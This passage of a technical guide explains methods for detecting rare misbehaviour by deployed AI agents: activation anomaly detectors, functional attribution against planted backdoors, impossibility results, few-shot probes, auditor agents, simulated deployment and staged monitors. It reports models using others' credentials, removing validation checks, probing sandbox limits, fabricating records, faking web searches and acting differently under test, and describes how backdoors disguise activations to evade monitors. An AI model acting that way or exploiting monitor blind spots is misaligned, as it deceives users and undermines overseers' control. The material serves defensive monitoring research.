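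Most of the methods, such as Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, scored each question on its own, as an operator would need to do to catch dangerous behaviour the first time it occurs. Other methods used a whole batch of unlabelled test questions. The best of these, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted questions vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most and gives extra weight to questions that lie far out in that direction. If many questions make the model follow Bob's rule, they will probably shift its activations in the same direction, which makes that direction stand out.

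This method needs the anomalous cases to make up a reasonable share of the batch. After rescaling, the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. If a share ε of the batch lies a distance d away from the rest in one direction, the variance in that direction increases by

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

If half the questions are Bob's and they lie 3 units away, the variance rises from 1 to 3.25, which is easy to see. If one run in a million is an incident and incidents lie 10 units away, the variance rises only from 1 to 1.0001. The operator could use this method only on a much smaller set of runs in which incidents were already concentrated.

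### Detectors that worked on some tasks

In EleutherAI's experiments with the varied names on Mistral 7B, the best single-case detector had an average AUROC of 0.87 and the best batch detector had 0.94. The researchers had held out another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check the methods later. On that model, Johnston and colleagues report averages of 0.76 for the best single-case detector and 0.79 for the batch detector.

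The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the best single-case detector for each task, chosen after the results were known. It also shows whether Llama had learned to follow Bob's rule on the hard questions.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama learned Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
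| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.95 | 0.58 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.96 | 0.56 | No |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 | No |

On tasks where Llama hadn't learned Bob's rule, there was no unusual behaviour to detect, so we can learn little about the detectors from their failures there. Llama had learned the rule for city populations, yet even the best detector did barely better than guessing on that task. The detectors averaged 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on sentiment. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

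Some tasks were harder than intended. For the science questions, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so Alice's own answers changed completely between fitting and testing. This can't explain all the failures, because the population questions had a similar flaw and the detectors still did well on them with Mistral.

A better predictor of success was how far apart the two kinds of questions lay in the model's activations. The researchers measured this as

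$$\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

where μ is the average activation for each kind of question, and tr Σ is the total variance of both kinds together. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, which means that the distance between the averages was less than a tenth of the typical distance between a case and the overall average. Few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator can't compute the ratio in advance, since doing so takes labelled examples of the unusual behaviour.

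Using several detectors didn't help much either, because they mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the sparse autoencoder count. Attribution features gave somewhat different results, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activations didn't improve detection.

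The cases where Alice and Bob give the same answer are closest to Christiano's problem. The batch detector's AUROC on Mistral was 0.93 in these cases and 0.96 when the two disagreed, so it could detect Bob without a strange answer. But it may have detected the mention of a Bob-like character rather than the model's use of Bob's rule. The model has to recognise the character before it can choose a rule, and the tests don't separate these steps. An agent whose misbehaviour is triggered by something subtler than a name may be harder to detect.

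EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and made further work on the problem a lower priority. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. Llama was also the more capable of the two models. Detection may generally get harder as models improve, which would be worrying, but two models are too few to tell.

### Comparing how cases respond to changes in the weights

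In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026, ICML), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani made many small changes to a model's weights and measured which of its answers became more or less certain together. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, a change that makes the model less certain of one should make it less certain of the other. This method doesn't use the model's activations.

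The method builds on influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much each data point affects a fitted model. The classical formula for the influence of a training example z on a test case x is

$$-\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, which is larger when the model gives the answer a lower probability, and ∇ℓ records how the loss changes as each weight changes. The matrix H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights. For neural networks, H is enormous and usually has no inverse. A newer version replaces the formula with the covariance between the two losses across many slightly altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues adapted this version for detection, using trusted cases in place of training examples:

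1. Start from the trained weights and take 1,000 or more small, partly random steps, with a pull back towards the starting point so that the model never changes much.
2. After each step, record the loss for every trusted case and every test case, measured against the answer that the original model gave.
3. Compute the correlation between the test case's losses and those of each trusted case.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the test case if the average is low.

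Because the method uses the model's own answers, nobody needs to know the correct ones. Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under three altered copies of an image classifier. If a new photograph has losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the two sets of losses rise and fall together exactly, and their correlation is 1. If it instead has losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, the correlation is 0, which suggests that the classifier called it an aeroplane for a different reason than it did the trusted photograph.

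That reason could be a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of a photograph. Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why the method should detect backdoors. Changing the weights in some directions strongly affects performance on ordinary inputs, while changing them in other directions hardly affects it. A backdoor that depended on the sensitive directions would harm ordinary performance, and testers would probably notice. A hidden backdoor should therefore depend mostly on the other directions, so the loss on inputs containing the trigger should respond to different weight changes than the loss on ordinary inputs.

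They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the loss gradient took 208 directions for ordinary images and 1,605 for images with the trigger. By their formula, detection should work when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. The argument makes simplifying assumptions that don't strictly hold for neural networks, and the researchers present it as a source of intuition.

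### Results on planted backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. Attackers planted these by adding the trigger to some of the training images, usually with a false label. The benchmark scores a defence by how much it reduces the attack's success rate, A, and how much accuracy it costs on clean images, C:

$$\text{score}=\frac{A-C+1}{2}$$

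With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version of functional attribution that rates each image separately averaged a score of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. The next best method averaged 0.83, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A version of functional attribution that compares all the test images with one another reached 0.97.

These scores use thresholds chosen to maximise them, which requires labelled attacks. Competing detectors had the same advantage, but an operator wouldn't. The score also gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed attacks and a percentage point of lost accuracy. A detector that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly rejects 4% of clean inputs scores 0.93. In the operator's archive, it would catch nine incidents and raise about 400,000 false alarms.

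With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best competing method scored 0.59. Part of this decline may come from weaker backdoors, because even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65 if an attack works only 30% of the time.

The results for language models were more striking. Keenan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to answer requests with the same hostile sentence whenever a trigger was present. In the first test, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. In the second, it was a short biography describing the user as a software engineer. In the third, they trained the model to keep its activations normal when the tag appeared, so that a Mahalanobis detector would miss it. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

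| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Tag, with disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The disguise failed against functional attribution, but the researchers had designed it to evade a different kind of detector. A determined attacker could instead train the model so that its losses on triggered prompts rise and fall with those on trusted ones. Each test also used only 313 clean prompts, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 1%.

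The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per case for this model on a high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. For a model with eight billion parameters, it took 26 seconds. At that rate, one processor would need about eight years to check the operator's ten million runs, and agent runs are usually much longer than these test cases. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method only to check cases that a faster detector has flagged.

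### What planted backdoors leave out

Researchers use backdoors because they can't reliably obtain models that develop deceptive or anomalous reasoning on their own. A planted backdoor has a known trigger and an obvious effect, so it is easy to tell whether a detector works. But it is also a separate mechanism designed not to affect anything else in the model, and the geometric argument for functional attribution depends on this separation.

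Misbehaviour that develops in ordinary training may not be separate from the model's normal skills. An agent that deletes a customer's table without permission probably uses the same planning and database skills as one that deletes a table on request. Changes to the weights that disrupt authorised deletions would then also disrupt the unauthorised one, so the correlation would be high and the detector would not flag it. The only unusual step might be a failure to check for permission, which could have little effect on the losses.

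Trusted cases are also harder to find in deployment than in experiments. An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows which inputs contain the trigger, but an operator has to find runs in which the model did the right thing for the right reason, and a good outcome doesn't prove this. A small share of mistakes among the trusted cases seems tolerable. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simple average and from 1.00 to 0.88 for another version. But if a model flatters its users in most of its trusted conversations, comparing other conversations with them won't reveal the flattery, because it is part of the model's normal behaviour.

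Functional attribution can also flag harmless inputs. The researchers found that it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, although not as well as the best specialised methods. This ability makes it more versatile, but also suggests that ordinary changes in a service's traffic could cause false alarms, as the Swahili conversations did.

The quirky models are a somewhat more natural test, because Bob's rule affects the ordinary task of answering questions. Functional attribution perfectly separated Alice's arithmetic from Bob's. But the test questions were as easy as the trusted ones, the detector compared the test cases with one another, and simple activation-based methods had already done very well on arithmetic. Testing on city populations with Llama, where those methods failed, would be more informative.

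### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may improve on these results, but there are mathematical limits on what any detector can guarantee. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find before anyone has seen the trigger. A test is efficient if its computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

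If the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, the attacker can hide the backdoor with a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to produce without a secret key. Roughly speaking, the backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and misbehaves only if it does. To find an input that sets off the backdoor, the tester would have to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that, for some backdoors, no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from a clean one, even if the tester can read all of the model's weights.

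A monitor in deployment has an easier task, because it sees the trigger when somebody uses it. It doesn't have to search for the one dangerous input among countless others, and only has to decide whether the input in front of it is dangerous. Christiano and colleagues studied this task as a game:

1. An attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f that answers yes or no.
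2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second model, f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The detector receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which it received.

The attacker can't choose the trigger. If it could, it might start from a model that already had an exception and produce a second model with an exception elsewhere, and the detector couldn't tell which was the original.

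When computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on how flexible the models are. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible combination of yes and no. The detector's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left\{\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right\}$$

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε. Suppose the inputs consist of just d cases that the models can label in every combination. The attacker can then change the answer to one of them, which affects a share 1/d of the inputs, and the result looks like any other legitimate model. The detector can succeed only if the backdoor affects a much smaller share than that.

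The winning detector predicts the answer to an input from the model's answers to other inputs. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. If the detector learns from 250,000 random inputs, its prediction of the original model's answer is wrong at most 0.4% of the time. If the model is backdoored, there is up to a 22% chance that it gives an altered answer to at least one of those inputs, which could make the prediction wrong. The detector therefore repeats the process with fresh inputs and raises an alarm if most of its predictions disagree with the model's actual answer.

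For networks with billions of weights, the VC dimension may also be in the billions. No detector could then be guaranteed to do better than random guessing, even against a backdoor that affects only one input in a million. The detector above also has to learn the model's behaviour from scratch for every vote. Christiano and colleagues showed that any class of models that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and that the reverse isn't true. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, detection takes no longer than running one tree. But if a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient detector works for all programs of moderate size.

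### Do the theorems apply to ordinary training?

The impossibility results assume an attacker who uses cryptography to hide a mechanism. Ordinary training involves no secret key and has no obvious tendency to produce unrecognisably scrambled mechanisms, so the results don't show that misbehaviour from ordinary training is undetectable. They do show that no efficient detector can cover everything a large network could compute, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to rely on some property of how training shapes a model.

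The favourable results don't apply to ordinary training either. They assume a random trigger, an original model without the backdoor, and a second model that differs from it on very few inputs. An agent that deletes tables without permission may never have had a version without this behaviour, and it will misbehave in situations that share features, such as a full disk and an approaching deadline. The voting detector would learn from the agent's other runs that the agent deletes tables in these situations, so it would correctly predict the next unauthorised deletion and raise no alarm.

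## Training a detector from a handful of incidents

A detector that only compares new runs with trusted ones can miss an unauthorised deletion that resembles them. Once reviewers have confirmed one such deletion, the operator can also compare new runs with that incident. Even a few incidents indicate which direction of deviation is dangerous, which an anomaly score can't do because it weights all directions equally.

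Suppose the operator records 100 features of each run and rescales them so that harmless runs vary independently in each, with a standard deviation of 1. Incidents vary in the same way but are shifted by 5 standard deviations in one direction. The Mahalanobis distance combines this shift with random variation in all 100 features, so a threshold that catches half of new incidents also flags about 5% of harmless runs. If the operator knew the direction and measured runs only along it, a threshold that caught half of new incidents would flag only about three in ten million harmless runs.

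The operator can estimate the direction by subtracting the average harmless run from the average incident. The estimate also contains the incidents' own random variation, which shrinks as their number n grows. If the true shift is δ and there are d features, new incidents lie roughly

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2+d/n}}$$

standard deviations from harmless runs along the estimated direction. The table gives the false alarms in ten million runs when the threshold catches half of new incidents.

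| What the operator knows | Distance along the direction used | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents (Mahalanobis distance) | – | about 500,000 |
| 1 incident | 2.2 | about 130,000 |
| 3 incidents | 3.3 | about 5,000 |
| 10 incidents | 4.2 | about 120 |
| The exact direction | 5.0 | about 3 |

Results on real data will be worse than calculated. With 8,192 independent features, three incidents would give a distance of only about 0.5, though activations are usually so strongly correlated that they behave like far fewer features. The calculation also assumes that all incidents deviate in the same direction. An incident that deviates in another direction would score like a harmless run, however unusual it was, so the operator should keep the anomaly detector too.

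### Fitting a probe to three incidents

A language model produces a set of activations for every token, so a probe usually starts by combining them into one set, for example by averaging them or by using only the last. The centroid probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested then computes the average for the positives (the examples of the behaviour sought), ā₊, and the average for the negatives, ā₋. It scores a new case a by the difference between two cosine similarities:

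$$s(a)=\cos(a,\bar a_+)-\cos(a,\bar a_-)$$

This probe needs no training beyond the two averages. With a single positive, ā₊ is simply that example.

A linear probe instead learns a weight for each activation. It converts the weighted sum θ·a + b into a probability, and the training algorithm chooses θ and b to minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2-\sum_i w_i\log P(y_i\mid a_i)$$

where P(yᵢ | aᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label of example i. The first term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with thousands of activations and only three incidents could separate its training examples perfectly in endless ways, most of them useless on new cases.

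The factor wᵢ compensates for class imbalance, which here is three incidents against 1,750 harmless runs. Without it, a probe can achieve a low loss by giving every run a probability of about 0.2% of being an incident. The usual "balanced" setting gives each example in a class of size N_c the weight N/(2N_c), where N is the total number of examples. Each incident then weighs about 292 and each harmless run about 0.5, so one incident counts as much as 583 harmless runs.

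Weighting forces the probe to fit the incidents but adds no information about them, so the probe may also fit their accidental features. Weighting also inflates the probe's probabilities, because the probe learns as if half of all runs were incidents. At the operator's base rate of one in a million, an output of 99% means only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, even if the probe is otherwise accurate. The operator should therefore use the output to rank runs.

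Harmless examples are easy to get. If the operator draws 1,750 runs at random from the archive and labels them all as harmless, the chance of including any of the seven undiscovered incidents is about 0.1%. Using many harmless runs also makes the estimated direction more accurate. If the operator matched three incidents with only three harmless runs, random variation in the harmless average would add as much error as variation in the incidents, and d/n in the formula would become 2d/n. For a centroid probe, using many harmless runs therefore reduces this error about as much as doubling both the incidents and the harmless runs in a matched set.

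### Spam and dishonest answers as substitutes

Tyagi and Heimersheim used two tasks to test whether extra negatives help in practice. The first was detecting spam in emails from the company Enron, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. The second used activations from Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty by pressuring a model to say something false. For example, a prompt might say that the user's boss insists the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1905. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so a false answer reflected dishonesty and not ignorance.

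They trained several types of probe on 1 to 10 positives and either 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. For comparison, they trained the same probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives. They repeated everything with ten random splits of the data. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average results of the five probes with the highest AUROC. The last two rows test the email probes on text-message spam.

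| Test | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

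The extra negatives improved AUROC most when positives were scarce, as expected from the argument about random variation. The results on text messages were less encouraging. All the extra negatives were emails, so the probes may have partly learned how spam differs from ordinary Enron email, which is of little help in identifying spam texts. An operator whose harmless examples all come from last month's traffic risks the same loss of recall when customers start using the agents differently.

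Probes on larger models also seemed to need fewer positive examples. In the Qwen3 family, spam probes generally improved with model size, especially when trained on ten or fewer positives. On text messages, however, probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat those on the 4-billion-parameter model.

Spam is a simple concept for a modern LLM, and Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that success at detecting it doesn't guarantee success on new and complex misbehaviour. They also read activations from only one layer per model, and an operator won't know in advance which layer is best. An operator with three incidents also couldn't identify the five best probes, because that takes a labelled test set.

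Half of the examples in each test set were positive, so the results don't measure the probes' precision when incidents are rare. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe is more useful for low-compute initial screening than for final decisions.

### Writing more positives

An operator can also use an LLM to generate more incidents. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones with varied structures, rejecting batches that contained exact duplicates. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and their recall by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Across all 13 probe designs, expanding the set of emails to three times its original size worked best.

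At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, particularly when the researchers started with very few real emails. With so many synthetic positives, a probe may learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style, the same risk as with the artificial agent failures described earlier. Centroid probes declined most, probably because repetitive examples shift the average directly. Only probes that used sparse autoencoder features kept improving at these ratios. A sensible precaution would be to have the same LLM write harmless emails too and add them to the negatives.

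The researchers tried synthetic positives only on spam. GPT-4o-mini had already learned a lot about spam in training, so the emails it generated could add information that the real examples lacked. For a new kind of misbehaviour, it may only be able to paraphrase the examples it is given. When the researchers read the generated spam, they also found some very similar emails that the automatic check had passed.

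Evidence from a deployed system also favours real examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content. OpenAI measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare the positives are. For hateful content, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from real use raised it to 0.843. For extremely graphic violence, the synthetic examples lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.093, and the real ones then raised it to 0.443. The synthetic set was mostly designed to correct a bias in how the classifier handled hateful content, so it was less likely to help with violence.

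### Choosing which runs to label

Finding real examples requires people to read runs, and selecting those runs at random would waste nearly all of their time. In active learning, the operator trains a detector, uses it to select runs for reviewers to label, adds the labels to the training data and repeats the process. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) describes the aim as reaching a given level of performance with fewer labels than random sampling needs, because expert labelling is limited.

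Markov and colleagues combined three ways of selecting examples. They chose some at random, which kept part of the training data similar to real traffic. They chose others that the classifier scored above a threshold, which were the most likely to be new positives. The rest had scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain, and these helped most to define the classifier's decision boundary.

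To test this, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 samples from real use, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The table compares the labelled samples with randomly selected ones.

| Category | Share with random selection | Share with active learning | Positives in 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | about 1 against 13 |
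| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | about 2 against 37 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | about 5 against 85 |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | about 70 against 800 |

The classifier also improved more in every category than with random selection. But hateful threats were about 300 times as common as the operator's incidents. If one run in a million is an incident, labelling 2,000 random runs would find 0.002 incidents on average, and a 22-fold improvement would raise this only to about 0.04. A pool of 500,000 runs would probably contain no incidents.

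The operator would do better to score the whole archive. In the example with 100 features, a probe built from three incidents would rank about 40% of other incidents among the top 2,000 of ten million runs. Reviewers who read those runs would find, on average, two or three of the seven missing incidents, which the operator could use to retrain the probe. OpenAI describes a similar method called LASER, which repeatedly combines simple classifiers on numerical representations of text with reasoning models to find data worth evaluating.

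A search that starts from known incidents favours similar ones. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) tested eight active learning strategies on rare classes of documents. The first examples in such tasks usually come from keyword searches, which can miss whole subgroups. When the starting set had this bias, labelling the documents the classifier was least certain about produced a classifier that found only 2% of test documents in the missing subgroups. Discriminative active learning found 55%. It trains a separate classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then selects the documents least like those already labelled for people to label next. Its overall F1 score was not significantly different from that of the best strategy.

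The operator's three incidents are also a biased starting set if staff noticed them because they were obvious, so it makes sense to use some of the labels on runs that resemble neither the known incidents nor the labelled harmless runs. But no strategy for choosing which runs to label is reliably best. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) cites earlier work in which a method that helped with one number of labels did worse than random sampling with another.

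When there are only three incidents, one wrong label corrupts a third of the positives. Random checks rarely reveal wrong labels, because reviewers agree on nearly all harmless cases. For each category, Markov and colleagues instead rechecked ten samples labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier rated above 50%, which exposed both false positives and missed cases. They also trained a classifier on each half of the data and used it to look for suspicious labels in the other half.

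### Provoking incidents with auditor agents

These methods all rely on incidents that have already happened. Real use supplies some that testing missed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from how users respond to it. This approach can't find incidents that no user noticed, such as a secret data leak, and it finds the others only after the damage has happened.

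An operator can instead try to provoke incidents in a setting where they do no harm. OpenAI's post on how it measures alignment describes auditor agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the environment and uses the model's response to plan its next attempt. OpenAI gives these agents a lot of computing power, partly because some of the failures they seek are too serious to risk in deployment.

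According to OpenAI, audits found models that:

- used other people's credentials to complete a task
- removed validation checks that blocked their progress
- tried to cross the boundary of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to recover lost data
- fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

These cases are closer to the operator's problem than spam is. OpenAI validates the findings and turns them into fixed tests for comparing models. It doesn't report how many cases the audits found or how much searching that took, so an operator can't tell from the post how many training examples to expect.

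*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a red-teaming agent that Anthropic developed to look for concerning behaviour in Claude 4. In a test, the agent found seven of ten behaviours implanted in models. It did so by producing many possibly concerning transcripts for a person to review. This still takes expert time, but the transcripts should contain far more incidents than random traffic does.

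### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Auditors show that a model can misbehave, but not how often it will. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that also uses realistic situations:

1. Draw recent conversations with the current model at random, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
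2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, and record these rates as forecasts.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare them with the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The audit would have revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. In this behaviour, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. This was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in that traffic, and it was fairly common, so this result provides little evidence about whether the audit can find rarer kinds.

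OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of behaviour rates from simulated deployments were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least that factor, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But in a preregistered test on GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

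The worst error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, with a simulated rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. An operator looking for training examples in 100,000 simulated replies would have found about two, compared with 35 in the same number of real ones. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they consider easier to fix than changes in what users ask.

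OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting the estimated rate for that selection. An operator who only wants training examples can skip the correction. If each replay of the situation that led to a known incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the misbehaviour again, 10,000 replays would produce about ten more incidents.

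Replays also help when the operator changes models. A probe works on the activations of one model, so the operator must retrain it for each new version. If the new version still misbehaves in the replayed situations, the operator gets new positive examples with that version's activations. If it doesn't, the operator can give it the old transcripts and record its activations as it reads them. But a model reading about another model's misbehaviour may not have the same activations as one that is misbehaving. The spam probes likewise use activations from a model reading other people's text, whereas the honesty probes use activations from a model that is itself lying.

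Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and databases. Williams and colleagues had another LLM imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 recorded runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. They gave this LLM the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model compared real and simulated continuations side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating LLM lacked the extra material, the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

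### Do provoked incidents resemble real ones?

An auditor finds the failures that it can think of and reproduce, but real incidents may have stranger causes. OpenAI reports that an agent disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. An auditor looking for sabotage might never try such an innocent request. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures that existing tests missed and that appeared when the company used a long-running model internally. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures.

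Rates of misbehaviour can also differ between tests and real use. In a study that OpenAI mentions, models that often reason about how others oversee them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in real use. A model may also recognise a simulated setting and behave differently there.

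The main danger in training a detector on provoked incidents is that they share features unrelated to the misbehaviour. If an auditor always makes a tool fail before the agent fabricates a record, a probe may learn to recognise failing tools. A good remedy is to use the auditor's unsuccessful attempts as negatives, because they have the same odd environments but no misbehaviour. Simulated deployment allows an even closer match between positives and negatives, because the model can answer the same conversation many times, usually well but sometimes badly.

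Even matched examples may represent the wrong kind of failure. Dubey's monitor, described earlier, detected planted failures but ranked unplanned ones no better than chance. An operator with enough provoked incidents can check for this by training the probe on those alone and testing it on the three real incidents. If the probe is useless and the real incidents are independent, the chance that all three score within the top 1% of runs is one in a million. A probe that ranks all three that high has therefore learned something about real incidents, though possibly only about ones as obvious as these. If it ranks them among ordinary runs, the operator should change what the auditors are looking for before collecting more examples.

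## Monitoring deployed systems in stages and estimating what was missed

Even if a probe ranked every real incident in the top 1% of runs, the operator would still have 100,000 archived runs to check, far too many for people to read. Operators therefore use monitors in stages. The first uses little compute and screens every run. It passes a small share to a monitor that uses more compute, which passes on an even smaller share, until only a few cases reach a person.

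The table shows the operator's ten million runs, ten of which are incidents, passing through three such stages. The recall and false positive rates are assumptions, and each stage's errors are independent of the others'.

| Stage | Recall | False positive rate | Runs examined | Incidents passed on | Harmless runs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 95% | 2% | 10,000,000 | 9.5 | 200,000 |
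| Reviewing LLM | 90% | 0.1% | about 200,000 | 8.6 | 200 |
| Investigating agent | 95% | 1% | about 209 | 8.1 | 2 |

People then read about ten runs, about eight of which are incidents. If the probe uses a ten-thousandth as much compute per run as the reviewing LLM, the first two stages together use about 2% of the compute the LLM would need to read every run.

In this arrangement, a run that one stage drops never reaches the next, so later stages can remove false alarms but can't raise recall. The operator should therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch nearly every incident, and accept many false alarms there.

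### How the errors of two stages combine

For two stages, the combined recall R and false positive rate F are

$$R=R_1\,R_{2\mid 1},\qquad F=F_1\,F_{2\mid 1}$$

Here R₂|₁ and F₂|₁ are the second stage's recall and false positive rate on the runs that the first stage passes on. If the two stages make independent errors, these equal the second stage's rates on all runs. The first two stages in the table then have a combined recall of 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and a combined false positive rate of 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 in 100,000.

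The two stages' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the features that lead a probe to flag a harmless run will often lead an LLM to flag it too. Suppose 100,000 of the operator's runs are legitimate security work, in which agents attack their own company's systems to test them. The probe flags all of these and 100,000 other harmless runs, for a false positive rate of 2%. The LLM flags 9% of the security runs and one in 10,000 of all other harmless runs, for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both rates are the same as before, but the LLM now passes on 9,000 security runs and 10 others, so the two stages together produce 9,010 false alarms instead of 200.

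The correlation ρ between the two stages' verdicts on harmless runs gives the general result:

$$F=F_1F_2+\rho\sqrt{F_1(1-F_1)\,F_2(1-F_2)}$$

In the example, the correlation ρ is only 0.2, and even a correlation of 0.05 would produce about 2,400 false alarms. The second term dominates more as the false positive rates fall, so multiplying the stages' separately measured rates can greatly underestimate the combined rate. An operator should instead measure the second stage on runs that the first has already flagged. In the example, the LLM's false positive rate on those runs is 4.5%.

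The same formula holds for recall, using the correlation between the probe's and the LLM's verdicts on incidents. Combined recall rises slightly when both tend to miss the same incidents, because some of those the LLM would miss have already been missed by the probe. If the LLM would miss every incident that the probe misses, the combined recall is 90% instead of 85.5%.

Shared blind spots do more damage when the operator relies on one monitor to catch what another misses. Suppose both monitors see every run and either can raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, they would together miss 0.5% of incidents (5% of 10%). If the LLM misses everything that the probe misses, they miss 5%, ten times as many. Shared blind spots also weaken audits, in which a second monitor checks the runs that the first one let through.

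### Probes in front of an LLM at Google

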